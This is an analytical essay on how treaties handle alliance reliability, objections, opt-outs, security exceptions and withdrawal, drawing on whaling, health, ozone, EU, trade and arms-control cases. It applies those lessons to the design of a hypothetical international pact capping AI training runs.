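Statistical studies in the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) argues that this figure is misleading because many treaties promise less than people assume. Some apply only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and others do not require members to fight at all. For each war, the paper identified which of the states involved had alliances, then checked whether each treaty's conditions had been met and whether the ally did what it had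 promised. On this measure, states kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

Checking whether allies did what their treaties required is a fairer test, but states can do well on it by promising little. Wars that a treaty does not cover are not counted, and an ally that promised only neutrality keeps its promise by staying out of the war. Downs and colleagues made the same criticism of treaties in general, comparing states that comply with undemanding treaties to orchestras that play easier music.

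Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the study to 2003 in a 2018 reassessment and found that states had fulfilled only 50% of their commitments, and 41% of those in defence pacts. Storm reviews these results in *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), written for Norway's defence research institute, and also gives a rate of 13.95% for defence pacts without stating the period. That rate equals six out of 43, and there were 43 cases after 1945, so it very likely refers to those years. If so, the 41% rate for the whole period implies that allies kept their promises in 36 of the 59 earlier cases, or 61%.

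The study's counting rules probably exaggerate the fall from 61% to 14%. An ally counts as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. When China shelled islands that Taiwan held in 1958, the US sent warships and escorted supply convoys, and China did not take the islands. The study still counts the US as having broken its promise. In 1969 El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war while the US had defence commitments to both. The study counts that as two broken promises, although the US could have kept one only by fighting the other ally.

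The study also covers only wars between states, so it leaves out the attacks of September 2001. Only 19% of the defence alliances in force between 1945 and 2003 went through a war that counted as a test, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Storm argues that the strongest alliances deter attacks and so never enter the data. That is plausible for NATO, but some alliances go untested because nobody wanted to attack their members, and their lack of broken commitments is weak evidence of reliability.

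The newest estimate of reliability is higher. Using updated data and several counting rules, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over 200 years. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a small number of closely related cases accounts for the low figure in that group. None of these overall rates separates treaties that fix each member's contribution from those that leave it open, so they cannot show whether wording like Article 5's makes allies less reliable.

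### When holding back means continuing to build

About half of NATO's members stayed out of the Libyan campaign, and the other half still carried it out. An ally that stays out saves money and lives, but it does not usually gain a military lead over the allies that fight. If half the members of the ten-state training pact stayed out of its cap, however, the other five would fall behind them and soon have a strong reason to give up the cap too.

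Article 5's wording would therefore be a poor model for the cap, because it would let every government choose its own limit. It would work much better for duties to help other members. If AI agents disabled one member's hospitals, another member could send engineers and a third could lend computing capacity. Each contribution would be useful even if some members sent nothing.

An AI safety agreement could divide its responses to a violation as the Rio Treaty does. A two-thirds vote might oblige every member to stop selling advanced chips to the violator, while no member would have to take part in an attack on the violator's data centres. Whether a member may attack alone is a separate question. Mexico's refusal suggests that a member outvoted on trade might ignore the vote. The drafters should decide beforehand what happens if a member refuses, particularly one that makes most of the chips.

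The low rates of alliance reliability do not predict how reliably members would keep an AI pact, because most defence alliances never face a war that tests them, whereas a training cap is tested whenever a laboratory wants a larger run. The closest comparison in the alliance data is a non-aggression pact, which states also keep by not acting. Frequent tests at least give members a record to judge each other by. NATO's members could see American troops in Germany long before any war, and inspectors at the largest data centres could give members of a training pact similar evidence that the others were keeping to the cap.

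A government in an AI agreement could easily repeat Corinth's and Italy's arguments. It might say that it had already promised a company permission for a large training run, or promised an ally outside the pact a model that only such a run could produce. If the pact excused members with prior commitments, a government could make one shortly before joining. The drafters could require each state to list its existing commitments when it joins, and refuse exceptions for any commitment not listed. They would also need to name someone other than the member claiming an exception to decide whether it applies.

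## How have treaties let members stay in but refuse a particular duty?

Members of a treaty on whaling, disease or pollution have to keep changing its rules, while an alliance can keep the same promise for decades. The treaty's negotiators have therefore had to decide in advance what happens when most members want a new rule and one does not.

### Whaling and the ninety-day objection

The 1946 whaling convention sets catch limits, seasons and protected species in a Schedule, which members can change without rewriting the treaty. Under Article V of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention For The Regulation Of Whaling*, a change needs three-quarters of the members voting, and it binds every member after 90 days unless one objects. An objection delays the change for everyone by at least another 90 days, during which other members can also object. The change then binds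 all members except the objectors, each of which stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

The extra time protects a whaling country from being bound by a limit that a competitor has just refused. But it also lets a single government delay a rule for members that want it. The Commission notified members of several changes on 6 July 1971. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, the unopposed changes took effect on 5 October, but one that Japan and the Soviet Union opposed did not take effect for the other members until 3 January 1972.

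In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). Peru soon withdrew its objection. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987, although Russia has kept the objection.

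Norway also kept its objection. It paused its commercial hunt in the late 1980s, resumed it in 1993 and still sets its own quotas, though it must report its catches to the Commission (Mongabay, 2019). In 1993 the US formally found that Norway was undermining the moratorium, which allowed President Clinton to restrict imports of Norwegian fish. He chose not to, and Norway has faced few consequences for its refusal.

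Japan came under more pressure and withdrew its objection after the US threatened Japanese access to American fishing grounds. It had killed 5,519 whales under the objection in the 1985–86 season, according to Statista. IWMC, a group that supports whaling, also says that Japan withdrew it after political deals with Washington. Japan's fleets lost most of their access to the fishing grounds within a few years anyway, because the US reserved the fish for its own boats. The deadline for objecting had long passed by then, so Japan could not object again.

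Japan used Article VIII of the whaling convention, which lets a government license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Statista counts 17,637 whales killed under Japan's permits between 1987 and 2019. In a case brought by Australia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Although the treaty let Japan choose the numbers, the Court did not accept that Japan alone could decide what counted as research. Japan stopped the Antarctic hunt for a season, then started a new research programme there.

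At the International Whaling Commission's 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan asked the members to lift the moratorium on commercial whaling. It needed three-quarters of the votes and lost by 41 to 27, according to Earth Island Institute, which campaigns against whaling. Japan gave notice that December. The *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) gives 30 June 2019 as the date of exit, with commercial whaling to resume in Japan's own waters the next day. Leaving also meant that Japan could no longer run its research hunts in the Antarctic, Firstpost reported. Article XI of the whaling convention gives other members a month to give notice and leave on the same date, but none did.

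Iceland voted against the whaling moratorium but did not object in time, so it was bound by it. It left the treaty in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, which the Commission accepted by a single vote. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018) calls the reservation disputed and says that Iceland has used it to justify commercial quotas since 2006. Iceland could have had the same exemption by objecting in 1982, without spending ten years outside the treaty. Objection deadlines would have little effect if members routinely accepted such returns, but no other whaling country has yet rejoined this way.

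The moratorium survived these exemptions. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), another campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland from 1986 to August 2024, or roughly 1,150 a year. Estimates cited by The Maritime Executive put the number killed by commercial whalers in the twentieth century at about 2.9 million, or 29,000 a year. The moratorium explains only part of this drop, since catches had already fallen a long way by 1982 as whales became scarce. Demand was also weak, and by 2019 Japan was spending $46 million a year on subsidies for its whalers. Few other members would have gained by copying Norway.

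### Health rules that bind the silent

The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries detect and report outbreaks, apply the same principle to almost every country. When the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopts a change to the regulations, the change binds every party that does not reject it by a deadline. South Centre (2025), a think tank for developing countries, contrasts this with the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which binds only states that ratify it.

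The World Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus in June 2024. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. On 18 July, the US health secretary and secretary of state did so in a joint statement published by the health department. They objected to vague wording and to what they saw as WHO influence over American health policy. They also pointed out that if the US had done nothing, the amendments would have bound it "regardless of our withdrawal from the WHO".

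Ten other governments rejected the amendments, though most of them did not oppose the content. Seven of the eleven, including Canada, Germany and Brazil, said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. The members had made this problem worse in 2022, when they shortened the time for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to ten to get new rules into force sooner. Ten months was too short for some parliaments.

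Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected that 2022 change, so the older, slower timetable still applied to them. New Zealand used that timetable to reject the 2024 amendments in 2026. According to *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* (McLennan, 2026), the health minister said the country had not completed its domestic processes, but the foreign minister gave a different reason. Neither minister had asked the cabinet. An objection procedure can let whichever ministers act before the deadline decide a country's position.

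The WHO presentation *Update from the World Health Organization* shows that three versions of the International Health Regulations were in force at once. The newest applied to 184 of the 197 parties, an older one to nine, and a still older one to four. If the WHO's director-general declares a pandemic emergency, the 13 parties under older versions will not have accepted that such an alert exists. A government can reject the amendments without penalty, and the rejection stands until the government withdraws it.

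Refusing part of an amendment is harder than refusing all of it. The regulations treat a partial rejection as a reservation. If a third of the other parties object within three months, the assembly can refuse the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' purpose. A government can reject the whole amendment without anyone's consent, so one that dislikes a single article has some reason to reject everything.

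Despite these complications, the newest rules bound 93% of the parties without requiring ratification. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification after two years. But a government that is bound only because it stayed silent may do little to carry out the rules, and the regulations have no strong means of making it do more.

### When an outvoted member has to comply

Some changes to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals bind every party, even those that object. Under Article 2, the parties can make "adjustments", such as faster cuts in chemicals that the treaty already controls. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries that have later deadlines and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment normally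 takes effect six months after formal notice.

Suppose 150 parties vote, 105 of them developing countries and 45 not. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including a majority of each group. If all 105 developing countries and 22 of the others support it, it has 127 votes but still fails, because 22 is not a majority of 45. No single country has a veto, but either group can block a change if at least half of its voting members oppose it.

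The parties have reached every adjustment so far by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped them agree, since a government has less to gain from holding out when it knows the others can outvote it. The adjustments tightened the controls quickly. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. A party that cannot accept an adjustment can leave with a year's notice once it has been subject to the first controls for four years, but none has left.

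The parties to the Montreal Protocol need an amendment to control a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases but do not damage the ozone layer. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them, and the amendment came into force in 2019. The US ratified it only in 2022. More than 160 of the 198 parties have joined, and the rest have no duty to cut HFCs.

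However, a state that refuses an amendment can lose trade. Article 4 requires parties to ban trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties, and a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. For HFCs these bans start in 2033, and American manufacturers cited the risk of losing export markets when they urged the Senate to ratify the amendment. A non-party can avoid the bans if the parties agree that it meets the same limits, so a government with political reasons for staying out can still trade if it makes the cuts.

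South Korea joined the treaty in 1992, after the first trade bans began, and people often cite it as a country that joined because of them. Every UN member had joined by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett, who had doubted in 1994 that the treaty achieved much, later gave the trade bans much of the credit for its wide membership. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes and were keen to sell them, so the bans probably faced little resistance by then. They might have failed against a country for which giving up the chemicals was very expensive.

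The parties also decide jointly on some exemptions. When they phased out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, they let countries apply for "critical uses" that had no workable alternative. The US obtained an exemption for 2005 equal to over a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions shrank, and the last US exemption was for 2016. Alternatives improved meanwhile, but American farmers also had to justify their needs repeatedly to other governments, which Japan never had to do for its research whaling.

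Article 2 of the treaty explicitly allows stricter national measures, so a party can go further than the treaty requires without asking permission. The European Community did this when it ended most production of the main chemicals by the start of 1995, a year before the treaty's deadline.

### Denmark's exemptions

In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 50.7% to 49.3%. The treaty could not take effect unless all 12 governments ratified it. That December the other 11 agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, EU defence policy, parts of the cooperation on justice and policing, and any form of EU citizenship that might replace national citizenship. Danish voters approved the treaty in May 1993 with 56.7% in favour.

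Denmark got these exemptions because it could stop the others from going ahead. Britain had already used the same power to stay out of the single currency, and Britain and Ireland obtained exemptions on borders and justice when the members revised the treaty in 1997. Countries that joined later did not have this power, and none of them obtained an exemption from the euro. Sweden stays out of the euro by not joining the exchange-rate arrangement that countries must join before adopting it.

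The Danish exemptions had no expiry date, but they reduced Denmark's influence. Denmark has long tied its currency to the euro, so its central bank generally follows interest-rate decisions in which it has no vote. Under the defence opt-out, Denmark paid nothing towards EU military operations and could neither join nor block them. When the EU took over peacekeeping from NATO in Bosnia in 2004, Danish soldiers had to leave the mission.

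On 1 June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 66.9% of Danish voters chose to give up the country's EU defence opt-out, which ended a month later. Denmark only had to notify the other members to end it, but restoring it would require all of them to agree to a treaty change. Voters had refused to adopt the euro in 2000 and to loosen the justice opt-out in 2015, so an exemption may last for decades until something alarming happens.

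### The arithmetic of constructive abstention

The EU also lets any member refuse a single foreign policy decision. Such decisions normally need unanimity, but under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union an abstention does not block them. A member that abstains with a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the EU and should not do anything likely to obstruct it. If the decision concerns a military operation, the member does not have to pay for it either.

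The decision fails if the members making such declarations make up at least a third of all members and at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members and about 450 million people, this means at least nine countries with at least 150 million people between them. The 21 smallest members have only about 30% of the population, so the six largest could still act for the EU if all 21 abstained in this way. The eight largest members have over three-quarters of the population but are one country short, so they couldn't stop the decision by abstaining either.

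Neither extreme is likely, since a government that disliked a decision that much would vote no, and one no vote blocks it. In practice a few members abstain at a time. Cyprus did so in 2008, when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo. Austria, Ireland and Malta did so in 2022 over paying for weapons for Ukraine, and the others went ahead. Hungary abstained on an EU mission to train Ukrainian soldiers in 2022, but in 2023 it blocked further money for weapons. An easy way to abstain helps when a government only wants to keep out, but much less when it wants to stop the others or get something from them in return.

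### "Which it considers necessary"

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), contains the best-known security exception. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The words "it considers" suggest that the clause is self-judging, but for 70 years it was unclear how much of the sentence they applied to.

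Members seldom used the exception in that time, and some of their claims were weak. In 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports, arguing that it had to keep a domestic shoe industry for emergencies. Other members doubted this, and Sweden removed most of the limits in 1977.

A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in April 2019. Ukraine had complained in 2016 that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods across Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia answered that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed, holding that whether there is a war or an international emergency is a factual question that a panel can decide. A member may normally define its own essential security interests and judge what is necessary to protect them, but it must do so in good faith. It must state those interests clearly enough, and the measure must have some plausible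 connection with them.

Russia won the case because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected with it. Under this reading, a government in a real crisis keeps a great deal of freedom. Sweden would probably have lost a case over its limits on shoe imports, because it faced no emergency.

The US had told the panel that members alone decide when Article XXI applies, and it kept this view when it became the defendant. In December 2022 panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs the US had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds, because they found no emergency of the kind the article requires. The US refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the US had blocked new appointments. The rulings therefore never took effect.

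The EU, China, Canada and others retaliated against the US in 2018 by putting tariffs on American goods without waiting for a WTO ruling. It is less clear that other members copied the US in using the exception. Russia and the United Arab Emirates both relied on security arguments before the American tariffs began, so a general worsening of relations seems to explain the recent cases better than the American example does.

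### Limits that have to change every few months

The ten states in the hypothetical training pact would have to revise their limit often. On the whaling timetable, a lower limit would take effect three months after notice, or at least six if anyone objected. Under the health regulations it would take a year, and the HFC amendment took more than two years to bind any party. According to figures Finke cites, builders can finish a frontier data centre in about four months, so only an unopposed change on the whaling timetable would take effect before a new centre was finished.

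Shorter deadlines alone would not fix this, because some governments would reject changes they supported while they waited for their parliaments. The ten could avoid that by asking their parliaments only once, when they ratify the treaty. The treaty could let a council set the limit anywhere between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, by a vote that binds every member, as in the ozone treaty. Each parliament would know the strictest limit it might face before ratifying.

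Binding votes work for changing a number, but the ozone parties needed an amendment whenever industry moved to a chemical that the treaty did not list. AI developers could similarly avoid a cap on training by finding ways to improve models after training. A limit on capabilities, such as a ban on models that can break into secure networks unaided, would cover new methods. However, the council would have to keep changing the tests for those capabilities, and a parliament could not easily foresee what a new test might forbid. Governments would probably insist on an objection procedure for the tests, even if they accepted binding votes on the training cap.

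An objection to a duty in an AI safety agreement would do more harm than Norway's objection did in whaling, since Norway's hunt gave other countries little reason to resume theirs. The members could copy the ozone treaty and treat an objector as a non-party for trade in advanced chips. This could be a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, much as the loss of fishing grounds was to Japan. It would do little to deter the country that designs them, which might well respond as the US did at the WTO.

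Members may also object to a limit because they fear they will never get rid of it. The International Whaling Commission said in 1982 that it would reconsider the whaling moratorium by 1990, but lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter of the voters can keep it in place indefinitely. An AI limit could instead expire after a year unless the council renewed it. When a limit expires, the previous one should return, since otherwise a member that wanted to train freely would only have to wait.

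A security exception raises a different timing problem. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its ruling, and a training run would end long before a ruling that slow. If the ten want any check on claims of military need, a member would have to request an exemption before the run starts, as countries did when their farmers wanted more methyl bromide.

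## What happens when a treaty lets a state leave to protect its supreme interests?

A state that cannot get an exemption from a treaty's duties may decide to leave the treaty. Most major arms control treaties since 1963 have allowed this through a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Drafts of AI treaties now copy this wording, although it requires very little of a government that wants to leave.

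### How three governments agreed on the wording

American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the supreme interests clause in Moscow in July 1963 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The US worried that China might stay outside the treaty and test bombs, and the Soviet Union had the same worry about France. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, still suggested leaving out any mention of withdrawal. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, replied that a withdrawal clause was "absolutely essential" and that the Senate might reject the treaty without one, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. He offered to give up an article on peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange.

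The Soviet side then proposed a clause that would let a state withdraw in "extraordinary circumstances". Harriman objected that this might mean almost anything. He wanted to allow withdrawal only after a nuclear explosion in one of the banned environments, and only for a limited time afterwards. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Gromyko answered that such wording pointed at a possible violator, and that no one could restrict a state's right to leave anyway. Washington told Harriman to hold out. It thought the Soviet version would create a "totally illusory arrangement", which any party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason.

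By 22 July the Soviet text tied the circumstances to the treaty's contents, and the negotiators settled the remaining differences in the English translation. The US State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records that the English version would refer to "extraordinary events" and "subject matter", while the Russian stayed as it was. The two languages are equally authentic, so this can't have tightened the clause much. The Americans got a link to the treaty's subject, but not the condition that somebody must have set off a bomb. Each party could still decide for itself whether the circumstances justified withdrawal, and leave on three months' notice. This was close to what Washington had called illusory.

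### Who hears the reasons, and who judges them

A state that leaves the test ban treaty has to notify the other parties but does not have to explain why. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members except five agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, also requires three months' notice. But under its Article X, the state must notify the UN Security Council too, and must state the extraordinary events that it regards as having jeopardised its supreme interests.

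Brazil complained during the negotiations that these additions would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that they would, but justified them by citing the Security Council's responsibility for international peace, according to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*. Bunn had helped negotiate the treaty for the US.

Later treaties changed the details. Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires 90 days' notice and the same statement of reasons, and the state must also notify the convention's Executive Council. A state that leaves the convention keeps its duties under other international law, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons in war. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has a similar clause with six months' notice, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* explains.

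None of these treaties names anyone to decide whether a state's reasons for leaving are good enough. A state may leave the NPT "if it decides" that the events have occurred, and its statement need only list the events "it regards" as serious. Joyner concludes in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that the clause is self-judging except for the general duty of good faith. Kirgis (2003) adds in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the treaty has no procedure for establishing whether a state has met that duty.

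Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Security Council receives a withdrawing state's reasons so that it can act on them, and that it may delay the withdrawal, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. Joyner thinks the Council can criticise the reasons but cannot overrule them. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the UN Charter lets the Council give binding orders to any state that threatens the peace, whether or not that state belongs to the NPT. The Council could therefore order a state that had validly left to keep admitting inspectors, without ruling on its reasons.

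But each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto such an order to protect itself or a friendly state that leaves a treaty.

### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency's board asked to see additional sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It blamed a joint US-South Korean military exercise and the board's request, which it said relied on intelligence that the US had fabricated.

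The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in April. Most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China opposed this, and the resolution only called on North Korea to allow inspections. Direct talks with the US then led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

The crisis returned the next year, when the US prepared to attack the reactor site. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the US and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years.

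The 1994 Agreed Framework broke down after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, citing American threats of attack and blockade. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reported that it also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

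North Korea's way of counting the notice period is hard to defend. The NPT has no provision for pausing a notice, and a state that takes its notice back would naturally have to start the three months again. The notice period is also supposed to give the Security Council time to respond, and a single day's notice after a ten-year gap is too short for that.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have been invalid, or it may only have taken effect later than announced. Kirgis reads the notice requirement as a promise, so breaking it might entitle other states to some compensation without keeping North Korea in the treaty. Joyner agrees with the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. NTI, a research group on nuclear threats, calls this the generally held view, though the treaty's members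 have never jointly adopted it. Finke notes that the US still considers North Korea bound by the treaty. In May 2026, North Korea's envoy to the UN repeated that the country is not bound by it.

On 10 April, China and Russia blocked even a statement by the Security Council, the Acronym Institute reported. The Council later imposed sanctions on North Korea for testing nuclear weapons, rather than for leaving the treaty that forbade them, first after a test in October 2006 and again after a second in 2009. Four more tests and further sanctions followed, and AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) puts the country's arsenal at dozens of warheads.

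In 2004, France proposed that a state leaving the treaty should have to stop using the nuclear materials and technology it had acquired from others as a member, and return them. Germany proposed that a state should not be able to leave while it was violating the treaty. The French proposal might have done little in North Korea's case. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the country's reactor followed a published British design and that its uranium probably came from its own mines. The German proposal would have applied to North Korea, but someone would have had to establish the violation first, and North Korea had kept inspectors out of the sites that mattered.

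In 2009, the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. No state has left since, so nobody knows whether the permanent members would keep that promise if one of them wanted to protect the departing state.

### The US leaves two treaties with Moscow

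The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, because each side feared that the other might attack first if it thought it could stop the missiles fired in return. The treaty's supreme-interests clause required a country to give six months' notice before leaving. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the US left in June 2002. Bush said the treaty hindered efforts to develop defences against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states.

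Joyner stresses that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had little to do with the treaty's withdrawal clause. Bush cited a changed world and weapons the US wanted to build, not any particular event, and no state, including Russia, challenged his reasons. But Bush gave those reasons in a public statement, which Finke distinguishes from the formal notice. In the notice, the US did cite events. It said that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that several states were developing long-range missiles. Calling these gradual developments "extraordinary events" stretches the phrase, but the US did at least try to meet the clause's terms.

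The US began work on missile silos in Alaska within days of leaving the treaty. It installed its first interceptors there in 2004, and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. Russia's first response was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but not a threat to Russia, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the US left, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to give up land-based missiles with several warheads. START II had never come into force.

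Russia's stronger reaction came years later, in 2018, when Putin presented a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a new heavy missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as Russia's answer to American missile defence. The US withdrawal probably explains only part of this programme, because some of the research dated from Soviet times and Putin had an incentive to blame the US for the cost.

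The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later of deploying it. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to be banned, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

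On 2 February 2019 the US gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty. It suspended its own obligations the same day over the alleged violation, and Russia suspended its obligations in reply, so the treaty restrained neither government during the notice period.

On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the US tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. It sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024. Russia had offered not to deploy these weapons first. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by its offer. If the American accusation was right, Russia had already built the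 first new missile while the treaty was in force, so the US exit brought an existing competition into the open.

### Leaving the landmine convention before a war

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. Article 20 lets a state leave for any reason, even if its supreme interests are not in danger, provided it gives a full explanation to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, but if the state is then engaged in an armed conflict, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

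No state used Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention until 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect by the end of that year, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament quoted in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, said that mines would appear on Polish territory in any conflict, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Poland appears to be producing or developing mines, and that Finland, Latvia and Lithuania intend to develop or acquire them.

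The rule on armed conflict is meant to keep a government from dropping the ban just when it wants to lay mines. But a government that fears a war also has a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because it cannot leave once the fighting starts. The five states had to decide before they knew whether they would need the mines.

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005 and had been fighting Russian forces since 2014, so a notice of withdrawal would not have released it until the war ended. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention. Its notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence that relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article. Ukraine's foreign ministry explained that Russia was using mines and that Ukraine could not have predicted this situation when it ratified.

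Robert Kolb's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2026) examines whether Ukraine can suspend the landmine convention, which has no suspension clause. One could argue that the right to leave includes a lesser right to suspend. But a suspension would then have to meet the same conditions as a withdrawal, and would also have to wait until the war ended. Ukraine cannot justify suspension by citing a Russian breach either, because Russia never owed it any duty under the convention.

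Kolb thinks a fundamental change of circumstances is the only ground that might release Ukraine from its treaty commitment not to use mines. Ukraine may have assumed when it joined that it would not have to fight a neighbour that used mines while it had none. The argument could work even if the parties could have foreseen such a war, as long as they did not actually foresee it. But they undertook never to use mines "under any circumstances", which suggests that they had war in mind. Ukraine would also have had to consult the other parties first. Kolb concludes that Ukraine is still bound, though he thinks the change-of-circumstances argument deserves further study.

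Norway, Switzerland, Austria and several other states formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban convention. In December 2025 the parties agreed that the convention does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to keep working within it, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. They imposed no penalty, and many of them support Ukraine in the war. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some dropped from drones. The rule on armed conflict has settled Ukraine's legal position but has not changed what its army does. Russia did something similar in 2023 when it suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, which also had no suspension clause.

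Kolb wonders whether the rule will discourage other states from joining similar treaties. It did not stop Lebanon from joining the convention in May 2026, during an armed conflict. After the five departures and three new members, the convention has 162 member states.

### Fixed terms and escalators in the naval treaties

The naval treaties between the world wars had different exit rules. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the US, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Britain and the US could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. Any party could end the treaty on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, and as Finke points out, it did not have to give a reason. However, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year to discuss what to do next.

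A government that disliked the limits could therefore not use a crisis to leave at short notice. But a party at war could suspend most of its duties until the fighting ended if it decided that the war affected its naval security. This is the reverse of the landmine convention's rule, and it would have given Ukraine what it wanted. It probably suited a treaty meant to prevent an expensive peacetime race better than it would suit a ban on weapons that mainly harm civilians.

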